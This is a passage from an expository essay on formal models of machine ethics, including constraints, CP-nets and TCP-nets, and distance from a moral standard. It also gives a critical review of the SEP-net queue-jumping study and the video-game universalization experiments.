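- going to the front when the lane is open
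- taking the lane when it is closed.

A solution satisfies every constraint. Loreggia and colleagues propose that an action is permissible if it is one of several solutions, obligatory if it is the only solution, and impermissible if it is not a solution.

| Time until flight | Lane | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| short | closed | front, wait |
| short | open | wait, lane |
| long | closed | wait |

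The first two rows show the verdicts that violated Brown's Dominance condition. The constraints reproduce these verdicts because one constraint mentions the lane, but the modeller had to think of that exception and write it in.

Loreggia and colleagues match hard constraints to Kant's ethics because Kant also sorts actions into these three categories. They admit that his criteria are very different from a list of forbidden combinations, and they suggest separate sets of constraints for separate domains. Someone would still have to reach the Kantian verdicts by other means before the constraints could record them. Like filters, the constraints can forbid every option and offer no guidance to a consultant who has already pushed in.

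A soft constraint gives each combination of its variables' values a score, which is either a degree of satisfaction or a penalty. The modeller chooses a set of possible scores, a way to tell which of two scores is better, and an operator that combines the scores from different constraints.

| Kind of constraint | Possible values | Better value | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | true or false | true | true if all are true |
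| Fuzzy | 0 to 1 | the larger | the smallest |
| Weighted | costs from 0 to infinity | the smaller | the sum |

Loreggia and colleagues match weighted constraints to utilitarianism, because minimizing a sum of costs is the same as maximizing a sum of utilities. Fuzzy constraints rate an option by its worst component, which suits the view that a violation in any component should affect the quality of the entire option. The next table applies both methods to the airport example, using invented fuzzy scores and the costs from earlier. Each list gives the numbers for the rule, the other passengers' time and the traveller's own loss, in that order.

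| Option | Fuzzy scores | Smallest | Costs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late traveller, front | 0.4, 0.8, 1 | 0.4 | 200, 20, 0 | 220 |
| Late traveller, wait | 1, 1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0, 0, 500 | 500 |
| Consultant, front | 0.4, 0.8, 1 | 0.4 | 200, 20, 0 | 220 |
| Consultant, wait | 1, 1, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0, 0, 100 | 100 |

Under both methods, the late traveller goes to the front and the consultant waits. The weighted version again applies a penalty to each violation. Although it is matched to utilitarianism, it can also express a theory that treats breaking a rule as bad in itself.

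Fuzzy constraints behave differently when harms accumulate. If a headache scores 0.6 and a death 0.1, a million headaches still score 0.6, so they never outweigh the death. But ten deaths score no worse than one. Similarly, if the traveller lies to get to the front and the lie scores 0.5, it does not lower the option's score of 0.4.

Loreggia and colleagues ask which properties a combination operator needs to handle ethical requirements. One candidate, which they leave open to debate, is that combining two ethical preferences can never produce something "more ethical". Both operators here have this property, so a good deed cannot cancel a violation, and a benefit affects the result only if the modeller counts its absence as a loss.

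### Preferences with everything else equal

Some moral theories rank options without measuring how much better one is than another, so numerical costs suit them badly. For these theories, Loreggia and colleagues suggest conditional preference networks (CP-nets), which need no numbers.

CP-nets store ceteris paribus preferences, which hold when everything else is equal. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with a remark the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson made to his wife, that a round table is better than a square one. He meant that a round table is better than a square one of similar height, wood, finish and price, not that any round table is better than any square one.

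A CP-net has three parts:

- a set of variables, each with a finite number of possible values
- for each variable, a set of parents, which are the variables that affect the preference over its values
- for each variable, a table that ranks its values for every combination of its parents' values.

In one of Boutilier and colleagues' examples, a diner always prefers fish soup to vegetable soup. She prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup, so soup is the parent of wine in the network.

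A worsening flip changes one variable to a less preferred value and leaves the others alone. One outcome is better than another if a chain of worsening flips leads from the better to the worse. Here a single chain connects all four dinners:

fish soup, white wine ≻ fish soup, red wine ≻ vegetable soup, red wine ≻ vegetable soup, white wine.

The middle step changes only the soup. It means the wrong wine with the right soup is better than the right wine with the wrong soup. Nobody stated this priority, but it follows from the two tables.

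To find the best outcome, one starts with the variables that have no parents, gives each its preferred value, and works down the graph. If the restaurant has run out of fish soup, one sets the soup to vegetable and then chooses red wine. The time required grows only in proportion to the number of variables. The method requires that no variable be its own ancestor. This condition also guarantees that at least one ranking fits all the tables.

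### Comparing two outcomes

Finding the best dinner is easy, but deciding which of two dinners is better can be very hard, because the chain between them may be long and may change the same variable many times. The difficulty depends on the shape of the graph. The first three rows of this table give results from Boutilier and colleagues for variables with two values and a limited number of parents.

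| Graph | Cost of comparing two outcomes |
|---|---|
| Each variable has at most one parent | at most proportional to the square of the number of variables |
| No loops, even ignoring the direction of the arrows | polynomial |
| At most one directed path between any two variables | NP-complete |
| Cycles allowed | PSPACE-complete |

Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014) proved the last result in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*. An NP-complete problem is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check, and no known method solves all such problems quickly. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones. Goldsmith and colleagues also showed that when cycles are allowed, checking whether the preferences contradict one another is just as hard.

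A machine with little time can sort its options into an order that never contradicts the CP-net, which takes much less computation. But if the CP-net does not determine which of two options is better, the sorting procedure may put either one first, and in moral cases these undetermined choices are the ones that matter most.

### Why the moral trade-off is missing

Take two variables, neither of which is a parent of the other, with the tables

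comply ≻ violate

harm averted ≻ harm done.

Changing one variable at a time gives four comparisons:

(comply, averted) ≻ (comply, done)

(comply, averted) ≻ (violate, averted)

(comply, done) ≻ (violate, done)

(violate, averted) ≻ (violate, done).

The best outcome is to comply with the rule and avert the harm, and the worst is to violate the rule without averting the harm. The CP-net does not compare (comply, done) with (violate, averted), the pair involved in almost every hard case so far. The late traveller can catch her flight only by jumping the queue, and in another case someone can save two people only by killing one.

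Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that ceteris paribus statements don't settle trade-offs of this kind. This may not matter much in a product catalogue, where the best combination is often in stock. But a moral rule is hardly needed unless following it means giving something up.

Making one variable the parent of the other would not give it priority here. The soup took priority over the wine because changing the soup reversed the preference between wines. Averting harm is better whether or not one complies with the rule, so the table for harm would have two identical rows and the four comparisons would stay the same.

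In fact, no CP-net with these two variables can rank all four outcomes in the order

(comply, averted) ≻ (comply, done) ≻ (violate, averted) ≻ (violate, done).

The middle two outcomes differ in both variables, so any chain of flips between them must pass through the best outcome or the worst. Either way, at least one flip is an improvement, so no chain of worsening flips can connect them.

The gap affects the traveller differently depending on how one derives permissions from the ranking. If an option is permissible when no available option is better, the traveller and the consultant may each wait or go to the front. If a permissible option must be at least as good as every other, both face a moral dilemma. Neither reading upholds the rule in one case while allowing an exception in the other.

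### Stating which variable matters more

Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony (2011), in *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance*, add statements of relative importance, for instance that a passenger cares more about how long the journey takes than about which airline she flies with. They call the result a TCP-net, where the T stands for trade-offs. If X and Y are variables whose preferences do not depend on each other, an importance arc from X to Y means that

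(x, y, w) ≻ (x′, y′, w) whenever x is better than x′,

for any values y and y′ of Y and any fixed values w of the remaining variables. In other words, no improvement in Y can make up for a loss in X.

An arc from compliance to harm therefore ranks (comply, done) above (violate, averted), and an arc from harm to compliance reverses that ranking. Either arc puts the four outcomes in lexicographic order.

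A TCP-net can also make the relative importance of two variables depend on the values of other variables. In one example, a smoker is flying from Israel to the United States. On a KLM day flight, a stopover is more important to him than business class, because he likes the casino at Amsterdam airport. On a British Airways day flight, business class is more important, because Heathrow has few good places to smoke.

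The same device produces exceptions to the queue rule if the relative importance of compliance and harm depends on the time until the flight. With three hours to spare, compliance is more important and the consultant must wait. With twenty minutes, averting the harm is more important and the traveller should go to the front. If the relative importance also depends on whether the lane is open, the rule takes priority again when the lane opens. Each exception is a row in a table, so a reader can see which fact changed the verdict, but someone must still supply the rows.

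Importance statements can contradict each other. Suppose a modeller makes the queue rule more important than a promise, the promise more important than averting a harm, and averting the harm more important than the queue rule. Following only the queue rule is then better than keeping only the promise, which is better than averting only the harm, which is better than following only the queue rule. Brafman and colleagues prove that a TCP-net is consistent if its graph, including arrows for the influence of the facts that determine importance, has no directed cycle under any combination of those facts.

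### Small harms that add up

An importance arc covers outcomes that differ in two variables. Suppose that complying would cause two separate harms, each represented by a yes-or-no variable, and that the rule is more important than either. The TCP-net then implies

(comply, done, done) ≻ (violate, averted, done)

(comply, done, done) ≻ (violate, done, averted).

The TCP-net does not rank (comply, done, done) against (violate, averted, averted), because these differ in all three variables. Someone who always puts the rule first could accept this TCP-net, and so could someone who assigns a penalty of 100 to a violation and 60 to each harm. For the second person, averting one harm does not justify a violation, but averting two does, because their penalties total 120. The importance arcs are correct for both people, even though they disagree when a violation would avert both harms.

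Making one harm more important than the rule whenever the other harm occurs anyway would produce the second person's verdict, but it would misrepresent her view, because averting one harm is still worth only 60 to her. For someone who always ranks the rule above a single harm, no set of importance arcs gives the right verdict on both harms together.

Ordinary CP-nets have the same gap. Boutilier and colleagues extend the dinner example with a main course. The diner prefers meat to fish, and she wants fish soup before meat but vegetable soup before fish. Compare

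- fish, vegetable soup and red wine
- meat, vegetable soup and white wine.

The first dinner has the wrong main course, while the second has the right one but the wrong soup for it and the wrong wine for that soup. The main course has priority over the soup and over the wine, but we cannot infer from this whether it outweighs both together.

Brafman and colleagues restrict importance to pairs of attributes because they think people do not naturally make statements about more than two, and because allowing such statements would make the computations much harder. The claim about people seems doubtful in ethics, where it is ordinary to say, "You may break the promise if enough people would suffer."

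In a conditional preference network, a modeller can represent complex trade-offs by merging variables. Merging the rule with twenty separate yes-or-no harms creates a variable with more than two million values, which the modeller must rank. If the harms are alike, the modeller can replace them with a single count from 0 to 20. An arc from the rule to this count would make the rule outweigh any number of harms. To allow an exception at twelve harms, for example, the modeller must merge the count with the rule and rank 42 combinations. Ranking that many is manageable, but the model does not include the reason for choosing twelve.

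### Duties that follow a violation

CP-nets do better with obligations that arise because someone breaks another obligation. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) describes Cattown, whose mayor has forbidden dogs. There should be a fence if there is a dog, and no fence otherwise.

They translate each obligation into a row of a table. The facts that trigger the obligation become parents, and doing what it requires ranks above not doing it. For Cattown this gives

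no dog ≻ dog

if there is no dog: no fence ≻ fence

if there is a dog: fence ≻ no fence.

The preference about fences reverses when there is a dog, so the flips form a single chain:

no dog, no fence ≻ no dog, fence ≻ dog, fence ≻ dog, no fence.

A resident who keeps a dog ought to put up a fence, but would do better to have no dog. The same method applies to Chisholm's man and his neighbours. It produces the earlier ranking of four worlds without a separate list of priorities.

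The method also commits the modeller to a comparison that Chisholm's sentences leave open. Since going is better than staying at home with everything else equal, going unannounced must be better than staying at home when the man cannot telephone. But if an unannounced visit would give a frail neighbour a dangerous shock, he should stay at home unless he can call first. We could make the preference for going depend on whether he calls, but the preference for calling already depends on whether he goes, so the dependencies would form a cycle. The preferences would still be consistent, but going after a call would be incomparable with staying at home without calling, so the model would no longer represent his original duty to go.

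For the airport, we can combine conditional importance with a variable for apologizing. Its parent is compliance. Apologizing is better after a violation, and not apologizing is better otherwise. If averting the harm is more important when the flight leaves in twenty minutes, the traveller's four options rank as follows:

front, apologize ≻ front, no apology ≻ wait, no apology ≻ wait, apologize.

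She should go to the front and apologize, even though she was right to go. The obligation to apologize depends on whether she broke the rule, and the rule's table still ranks complying above violating. A filter or a single score loses this information.

### Two kinds of permission

This ranking requires the traveller to go to the front, but surely she should be free to wait and miss her flight. Brafman and colleagues allow blank entries in a table of conditional importance. If the entry for twenty minutes is blank, going to the front with an apology and waiting without one are incomparable, and no other option is better than either. She may then do either, as she should. But a modeller who had never thought about late travellers would also leave the entry blank.

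Calegari and colleagues address a similar ambiguity. In their example, the rules of Cattown explicitly permit people to keep a cat or not, but do not mention bobcats. John wants to keep a bobcat in his garden and thinks he may, but the mayor thinks he should have asked. Legal theorists call a permission strong if it is explicit and weak if it is only the absence of a prohibition. Standard deontic logic cannot express this distinction.

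The CP-net represents strong permission as indifference, so keeping a cat and not keeping one are equally good, all else being equal. It represents weak permission as incomparability, because the table for bobcats is empty. This splits the ranking into two parts, one with a bobcat and one without, and no chain of flips connects them. The CP-net shows that John and the mayor disagree about what follows when no rule exists, but it doesn't settle their dispute.

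Calegari and colleagues call outcomes in separate parts strongly incomparable. Outcomes are weakly incomparable if they belong to the same connected part but no chain of flips leads from one to the other. They think weak incomparability is easier to remove, because the modeller can add a dependency between variables. The pair (comply, done) and (violate, averted) is weakly incomparable, but adding a dependency ranks the two outcomes only by reversing one of the two original preferences in some circumstances. For example, to rank (violate, averted) higher, the modeller could make violating better than complying whenever the harm is done anyway, but this would also rank a pointless violation above compliance.

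Treating strong permission as indifference also causes trouble when a permitted act brings its own duties. Suppose people may keep a cat or not, but should put up a warning sign if and only if they keep one. Then

cat, sign ≻ cat, no sign ~ no cat, no sign ≻ no cat, sign ~ cat, sign,

where ~ means "equally good". The first outcome is better than itself, which is impossible. Boutilier and colleagues give the same pattern with abstract variables and warn against indifference between two values when a further strict preference depends on which of them holds. Rules of this form are common, since drivers may own a car or not but need insurance if they do.

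Neither kind of permission quite fits the late traveller. Her freedom to choose is deliberate, so an empty table is the wrong way to represent it. But if her two options were equally good, a slight improvement in one would make that option obligatory, as with the last theatre ticket.

### Measuring distance from a moral standard

Loreggia and colleagues suggest choosing one CP-net as the moral standard and ranking all others by their distance from it, so that one can measure how far a person's own preferences differ from the standard. They take this idea from Amartya Sen's *Choice, Ordering and Morality* (1974). According to them, Sen claimed that morality requires judgement among preferences, and he introduced meta-rankings, which are rankings of preference rankings, for this purpose. For example, a commuter may prefer pushing onto the train to waiting, yet consider it better to be someone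 who prefers to wait.

Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018), in *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, define such a distance. They compare every pair of outcomes under both CP-nets and add

- 0 if both rank the pair the same way, or neither ranks it
- 1 if they rank it in opposite ways
- a penalty p, at least 0.5 and below 1, if only one of them ranks it.

The total is then divided by the number of pairs that at least one of the CP-nets ranks. If the moral standard contains the two tables for compliance and harm, a person might agree with it about harm but prefer violating the rule to complying with it.

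| Pair of outcomes | Moral standard prefers | Person prefers | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (comply, averted), (comply, done) | the first | the first | 0 |
| (violate, averted), (violate, done) | the first | the first | 0 |
| (comply, averted), (violate, averted) | the first | the second | 1 |
| (comply, done), (violate, done) | the first | the second | 1 |
| (comply, averted), (violate, done) | the first | neither | p |
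| (comply, done), (violate, averted) | neither | the second | p |

With p = 0.5, the total is 3 and the distance is 3/6 = 0.5. By symmetry, someone who respects the rule but prefers doing harm to averting it is also at distance 0.5. If the rule is about queues and the harm is a death, the measure puts a queue-jumper and a killer equally far from morality. Sen's meta-rankings could separate them, because a ranking of rankings need not count every reversed pair equally.

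The measure also cannot detect disagreement about the trade-off. Two people may both accept the two tables even though one always puts the rule first and the other always puts averting harm first. Their ordinary CP-nets are then identical, so the distance between them is zero.

The exact distance is slow to compute. No polynomial-time algorithm can even decide whether it is zero unless P = NP. The 2018 paper therefore offers two faster approximations, whose average error never exceeded 10% in its experiments. *CPMetric* (2018) instead trains a neural network to estimate the distance.

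One of the two approximations extends each CP-net to a complete lexicographic order, taking the variables in a fixed sequence that fits the arrows of both nets. Where variables are independent, the modeller can choose the sequence. Suppose a person departs from the moral standard on only one of ten independent yes-or-no variables. The exact distance is about 0.25 when p = 0.5. If that variable comes last, the approximation reverses only the 512 pairs of outcomes, out of 523,776, that differ in that variable alone, so the distance is about 0.001. If the variable comes first, about half of all pairs are reversed and the distance is about 0.5. Particular cases can therefore have large errors that are not visible in the average error. These errors arise because the approximation has to order outcomes that the CP-nets leave incomparable.

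Another difficulty is that the distance covers outcomes that may never be available. *Constrained CP-nets Similarity* (Alkhiri and Mouhoub, 2022) defines a similarity measure for CP-nets with hard constraints, which make some outcomes infeasible. These constrained CP-nets are closer to the moral cases, where the facts usually exclude the outcome everyone would prefer.

In *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, Rossi and Mattei (2018) describe how a machine could use the distance to advise someone or choose for them.

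1. Measure the distance between the person's CP-net and the moral one.
2. If it is below a threshold, follow the person's preferences.
3. Otherwise, go through the person's ranking until reaching a decision that is close enough to the moral one, according to a second threshold.

Loreggia (2018), in *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making*, reports an experiment in which following the ethical principles did not make decisions significantly worse as judged by the person's own preferences. This is encouraging for the method's users, but it doesn't show that the resulting decisions were ethical.

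The second step is the weak point. Someone who shares nine of ten moral preferences but prefers doing harm to averting it has an exact distance of about 0.25. If the threshold were 0.3, the machine would follow this person's preferences without correction and do the harm whenever it had a free choice.

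## Adding context and evaluation to preference networks, and the test on queue-jumping

In the last section, the time until the flight determined whether the queue rule or the harm mattered more. People judge by that time but cannot choose it, and a CP-net has no separate place for such facts. Awad and colleagues added a place for them in 2024, in the full version of their work on queue-jumping. They tested the resulting scenario-evaluation-preference network, or SEP-net, on people's judgements about 25 reasons for jumping a queue.

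### What an ordinary CP-net does with the situation

Their example is John, who is first in line at airport security when a passenger with a very early flight asks to go ahead of him. For security reasons, John never lets anyone in at an airport. Elsewhere, he lets people in if he is on time himself and refuses if he is late. A CP-net for John has three variables: the place, whether he is on time, and his answer. The first two are parents of the third:

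at the airport: refuse ≻ let in

elsewhere, on time: let in ≻ refuse

elsewhere, late: refuse ≻ let in.

John also prefers being on time to being late. Away from the airport, the CP-net therefore gives the ranking

on time, let in ≻ on time, refuse ≻ late, refuse ≻ late, let in.

Only the first and last comparisons help John answer the request. The middle one means he would rather refuse while on time than refuse while late, which is true but useless to him when somebody is waiting for a reply.

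The place does not cause this problem. Its table is empty, like the one for bobcats in Cattown, so outcomes at the airport are not comparable with outcomes elsewhere. SEP-nets treat every fact about the situation this way.

### Scenarios, evaluations and preferences

A SEP-net has three kinds of variable.

- Scenario variables describe the situation, such as the place and the reason for jumping the queue. They have no parents and no preference table.
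- Evaluation variables represent a person's assessment of the situation, such as how much worse off the queue would be. Their parents can be scenario variables or other evaluation variables.
- Preference variables have tables, as in a CP-net. Their parents can be of any kind.

The arrows must not form a cycle. Each evaluation variable has a set of possible values, such as −50 to 50, and a set of evaluation functions. If its parents have the values u, the function ef_u turns a value j into a number between 0 and 1.

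An outcome now assigns a value to every variable in the network. One outcome is better than another if

1. both describe the same scenario
2. both set every evaluation variable to the estimate that its function gives
3. the first ranks higher in the CP-net formed by the preference variables alone.

This produces a separate ranking for each scenario. To find the best outcome, one fixes the scenario, works out the evaluations and then chooses the preferred values. A SEP-net with only preference variables is an ordinary CP-net.

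In the airport example, the scenario variables are the time until the traveller's flight and whether the lane for late passengers is open. The evaluation variable is how well things would go if everybody in her situation went to the front, and the preference variable is the verdict, "OK" or "not OK". Suppose an observer rates the traveller with twenty minutes at 10 and the consultant with three hours at −30. The function (j + 50)/100 turns these ratings into 0.6 and 0.2.

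| Lane | Evaluation | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| closed | 0.5 or more | OK ≻ not OK |
| closed | below 0.5 | not OK ≻ OK |
| open | any | not OK ≻ OK |

The late traveller may go to the front, but the consultant may not. When the lane opens, neither may go to the front. The table needs a row for every value of the parents, and an evaluation can be any number between 0 and 1, so the modeller has to sort the evaluations into bands. The cut-off at 0.5 is as hard to justify as the thresholds discussed earlier.

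With a single yes-or-no preference variable, each scenario has only two outcomes to rank once the evaluations are fixed. The network is then a function from situations and evaluations to verdicts, and comparing the outcomes doesn't require chains of flips. A second preference variable, such as whether to apologize, would make more use of the CP-net. Awad and colleagues tested only networks with one preference variable and leave those with several to future work.

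### Fast rules and slow exceptions

The design follows dual-process theories from psychology, which divide thinking into fast thinking that relies on ready-made rules (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Moral psychologists have usually linked fast thinking to rules and slow thinking to weighing costs and benefits. For example, Bob follows a rule when he leaves something he can't afford on the shop shelf because stealing is wrong. Susan weighs costs and benefits when she compares the results and gives $5 for mosquito nets instead of spending it on chocolate bars.

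Awad and colleagues propose that people also use slow thinking to decide when to override a fast rule. They add that slow thinking can be about what people would agree to as well as outcomes. For example, you may take coffee grounds from a colleague's desk if you know she would consent, perhaps because she will want some of yours another day.

Their main example of agreement-based thinking is universalization, which means asking what would happen if everyone felt at liberty to do the same. The words "at liberty" are essential because things would go badly if everyone became a dentist, but not if everyone were free to become one. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) describes universalization as one of several ways people decide whether an action is wrong. Levine et al. (2024) propose a related method, the "virtual bargain", in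 which a person imagines negotiating with the people who would be affected by breaking a rule, and breaks it only if they would agree.

In a SEP-net, an arrow straight from a scenario variable to a preference variable represents fast thinking, and a path through an evaluation variable represents slow thinking. In the table above, the row for the open lane is fast and the other two are slow. But the graph doesn't encode speed. An observer may need a while to find out whether the lane is open, but may see at a glance that letting someone through will do no harm. Researchers could check this interpretation by timing people's answers or by distracting them while they judge, but the queue study did neither.

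### Twenty-five reasons for jumping a queue

Awad and colleagues recruited 407 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk in 2020 and kept 301 after an attention check. Each participant read stories set in one place, either a deli (12 stories), a bathroom (7) or airport security (6). For each story, they answered yes or no to whether it was OK to skip the line.

Participants also rated how the queue-jumping would affect the queue as a whole, the first, middle and last person in it, and the queue-jumper. They then rated how much better or worse off people would be if everyone in that situation did the same. These ratings ran from −50 to 50. Finally, they rated how likely the situation was to occur, from 0 to 100. Half the participants gave their ratings before their judgements and half afterwards.

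The paper's appendix gives the average judgement for each story. The averages make sense only if 1 stands for "not OK", although the paper describes the opposite coding. Under the paper's coding, 79% would have approved of a customer skipping the line just to order a sandwich. The averages are also calculated from 131, 138 and 131 people in the three places, or 400 in total, so they seem to include most of the people who failed the attention check. These are the percentages for some of the stories, with the two question orders combined.

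| Place | Reason for going to the front | OK |
|---|---|---|
| Deli | is diabetic and urgently needs sugar | 89% |
| Deli | has come to repair the oven | 88% |
| Deli | dropped a spoon | 85% |
| Deli | wants more tap water | 56% |
| Deli | has questions about a catering order | 31% |
| Deli | wants another soda | 31% |
| Deli | wants a sandwich | 21% |
| Bathroom | is about to vomit | 86% |
| Bathroom | only needs to wash their hands | 46% |
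| Bathroom | has a friend at the front | 27% |
| Airport | flight leaves in 20 minutes | 59% |
| Airport | has a crying baby | 56% |
| Airport | flight leaves in 3 hours | 19% |

Only 59% of participants accepted the traveller with twenty minutes going to the front of the queue, although this discussion has treated her as a clear exception.

The answers also don't fit a slightly more refined rule, which would let people ahead unless they want the main service the queue provides. 89% accepted letting the diabetic customer go ahead, even though that customer wants to buy food, which is the main service. Only 31% accepted it for the customer with questions about catering, who isn't buying anything yet.

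Awad and colleagues infer from the intermediate percentages that participants were not using a simple rule. The percentages show only that participants were not all using the same simple rule. Each person answered yes or no, so a group of people with different fixed lists of exceptions would also produce intermediate percentages.

Universalization correlated more strongly with the judgements than any other rating. The worse participants thought things would be if everyone did the same, the less likely they were to accept the act. The benefit to the queue-jumper made little difference, and Awad and colleagues conclude that participants generally considered only the harm to others.

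That conclusion is too strong, because the analysis compares people who read the same story. Between stories, the queue-jumper's need seems to matter a great deal. The two stories about flights differ only in what the passenger stands to lose, yet acceptance falls from 59% to 19%. Perhaps nearly everyone agreed that the late passenger would benefit but disagreed about whether this was a good enough reason. Her need could also affect the answer through universalization, since anybody might someday need a practice of helping people who are about to miss a flight.

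### A paired test for people who were not paired

Awad and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to decide which arrows belonged in the network. This test is for paired data, such as two measurements of the same person. It takes the difference within each pair, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether the positive or negative ones dominate.

Many of the comparisons that Awad and colleagues made were between ratings from different people, which do not come in pairs. Each question order and each place had its own participants, as did each group formed by sorting participants according to their ratings. Nothing links the third person in one group to the third person in another, and a different matching could change the result. The test does suit a comparison of ratings for the spoon and the soda, because the same participants read both stories.

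The conclusion that question order had no significant effect holds under a better test, an ordinary comparison of two proportions. The largest gap was in the catering story, which 76% judged "not OK" in one order and 62% in the other. The next largest was for someone who needs to clean the bathroom, with 16% and 29%. The p-values are about 0.08 and 0.07, both above the usual limit of 0.05. Awad and colleagues suggest that order made no difference because people had already worked through the evaluations to reach their judgement. But order would also make no difference if the evaluations played no part in the judgement.

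The effect of place is harder to defend. Awad and colleagues used four stories set in each place and found that judgements about the airport differed from those about the other places. But the stories also gave different reasons for skipping the line, so either the place or the reasons could explain the result. The two most similar stories involve a forgotten jacket, and 80% of participants allowed the person to skip the line at the bathroom, compared with 50% at the airport. However, the person at the bathroom thinks the jacket is inside, while the person at the airport left it at the check-in counter.

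An arrow also seems to be missing from the reason for queue-jumping to the benefit to the queue-jumper. According to the text, the reason influences every rating except this one, but in the appendix this rating differs significantly in 46% of all pairs of stories, compared with 42% for universalization.

Awad and colleagues also conclude that participants sometimes treated the rule as inviolable, because in some cases the ratings were unrelated to the judgements. Their appendix suggests the opposite. In six stories, including those about the dropped spoon and the diabetic customer, universalization made no significant difference in any comparison, and at least 80% of participants accepted the queue-jumping. Because so many participants agreed that an exception was acceptable, there was little variation in their judgements for the ratings to explain.

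### Predicting each person's answer

The main test was to predict whether a participant would accept the queue-jumping, given the place, the reason and that participant's own ratings. Awad and colleagues divided the data into five parts, trained each method on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. SEP-Table is the simpler of their two networks.

1. For each story and each rating except the queue-jumper's benefit, sort the training participants into four bands by their rating.
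2. Record the most common judgement in each band.
3. For a new participant, look up the recorded judgement for each of the six ratings and take a majority vote.
4. If the vote is tied at three each, use the most common judgement for that place.

Their other network, SEP-SVM, replaces the bands with support vector machines (SVMs), a standard method that separates two classes with a boundary. XGBoost, the strongest competitor, combines many small decision trees. In the table, recall is the share of the target class that a method finds. F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of a method's positive predictions that are correct.

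| Method | Accuracy | F1 | Recall | Training time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-Table | 78.7% | 0.733 | 0.691 | 22 |
| XGBoost | 78.7% | 0.731 | 0.687 | 109 |
| SEP-SVM | 78.3% | 0.722 | 0.665 | 259 |
| Random forest | 76.5% | 0.712 | 0.686 | 303 |
| 100 neural networks | 71.7% | 0.662 | 0.655 | 181,955 |
| Single SVM | 71.2% | 0.649 | 0.630 | 6,157 |

SEP-Table and XGBoost have the same accuracy. Their F1 scores differ by 0.002, far less than the standard deviation of about 0.04 that each method's F1 had across the five tests. The 2024 article's claim that SEP-Table outperforms its competitors is therefore too strong, and a 2025 summary by Awad and colleagues describes SEP-Table as matching XGBoost in accuracy. The competitors also ran on their default settings, and tuning might have put XGBoost ahead. SEP-Table's clearest advantage is that it trains in a fifth of the time.

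The comparison omits the simple baseline of ignoring the ratings and predicting the most common answer to each story. On the 400 people in the appendix, this would be right 72% of the time, slightly better than the neural networks or the single SVM. That figure is slightly inflated because the same answers are used to make and test the predictions. Even so, the personal ratings and the preference network together seem to add only about seven percentage points.

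The scores also imply that about 42% of the answers belonged to the target class, which matches the share of "not OK" answers. If "not OK" was the target class, a recall of 0.691 means that SEP-Table missed 31% of the judgements that queue-jumping was wrong. For a machine deciding whether to push in, missing these is surely worse than classing acceptable queue-jumping as wrong.

Using each participant's own ratings makes the task easier than the one a machine would face. Someone who disapproves of an act may rate its consequences as worse to justify the disapproval, in which case the rating results from the judgement it is meant to predict. A robot at an airport would have no such ratings and would have to estimate the harm itself. The test omits this step, which is probably the hardest.

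The tested network also differs from the theory behind it. An evaluation function in SEP-Table returns a predicted judgement rather than an estimate of anyone's welfare. Four of the six votes come from ratings of the queue or someone in it, and participants tended to rate these alike. Universalization had the strongest correlation with the judgements but has only one vote, so it cannot change the result when those four agree. The direct arrow from the place, which is supposed to represent fast rule-following, only breaks ties. A tie would go against the queue-jumper at the airport, where 52% of the answers in the appendix were "not OK", and in their favour in the other two places.

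The test also did not include an unfamiliar exception. Every story in the test data also appeared in the training data. SEP-Table stores one judgement for each of the 600 combinations of 25 reasons, six ratings and four bands, and has none for a twenty-sixth reason. It therefore seems to have the weakness that Awad and colleagues criticize in other systems that learn from examples.

The network has no variable for whether an act breaks the rule against queue-jumping. It therefore does not distinguish the customer with the dropped spoon, to whom the rule may not apply, from the diabetic customer, whose need outweighs it. Both come out as "OK". It also cannot attach an apology to the second case alone. A modeller could add a variable for violations, but would first have to decide which of the 25 acts are violations.

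### Queues in a video game

Two related studies used a video game to present cases that participants could not have seen before. Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2022), in *Flexibility in Moral Cognition*, showed people clips of eight players lining up to collect water. Some maps have a single well, so the players need a line to share it fairly. Others have, for example, a long stream that everyone can reach at once, so a line only wastes time. Participants judged whether it was acceptable for a player to leave the line and go straight to the water.

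| Players who leave the line | Line needed | Line not needed |
|---|---|---|
| one | 28% | 89% |
| three or four | 57% | 97% |
| all eight | 72% | 95% |

These percentages are the share of "acceptable" verdicts. Every participant accepted leaving the line in at least one clip. This is better evidence against a strict rule than the questionnaire averages, because it is about each individual's judgments.

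The left-hand column also shows that participants found a violation more acceptable as more people committed it. Yet when all eight players had left and no line remained, more than a quarter of the verdicts were still negative. Kwon and colleagues suggest that participants may have held each player partly responsible for what the group did.

The delay a player caused could not explain the difference between the two kinds of map. A second experiment made this clearer by keeping the total time the same in every clip. The other players also had to fix their choices in advance, so a player who left the line could not start a rush. Participants still accepted leaving the line in 72% of cases where the line was not needed and only 20% where it was. In a third experiment, one group judged the acts and another said how things would go if everyone felt free to leave. The two groups' average answers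 had a correlation of 0.84 across 13 maps.

Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, calculated universalization from the map instead of asking for it. In their simulation, every player heads for the water by the shortest path, treats the others as obstacles and makes a new plan at each step. The universalizability of leaving the line is

Univ(s) = the average of W(w) over the simulated results w,

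where s is the starting position and

W(w) = −(total time in w − total time if everyone queues) / (time the last player needs if everyone queues).

Suppose eight players need 400 steps in total when they queue, and the last one finishes after 80. If they all leave the line, get in each other's way and need 480 steps in total, then W is (400 − 480)/80 = −1. The same formula gives the outcome of one player's act when applied to what actually happens if only that player leaves.

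The two calculations can give different results. On one map, the only well lies at the end of a narrow path, which players enter two at a time. A player leaves the line and slips in behind the first two. Total welfare and equality both rise, and the harm to others is small. Participants still judged the act wrong, and it would go badly for everyone if all the players did it. The act resembles the better-but-wrong acts described earlier, but the model includes a reason why this one is wrong.

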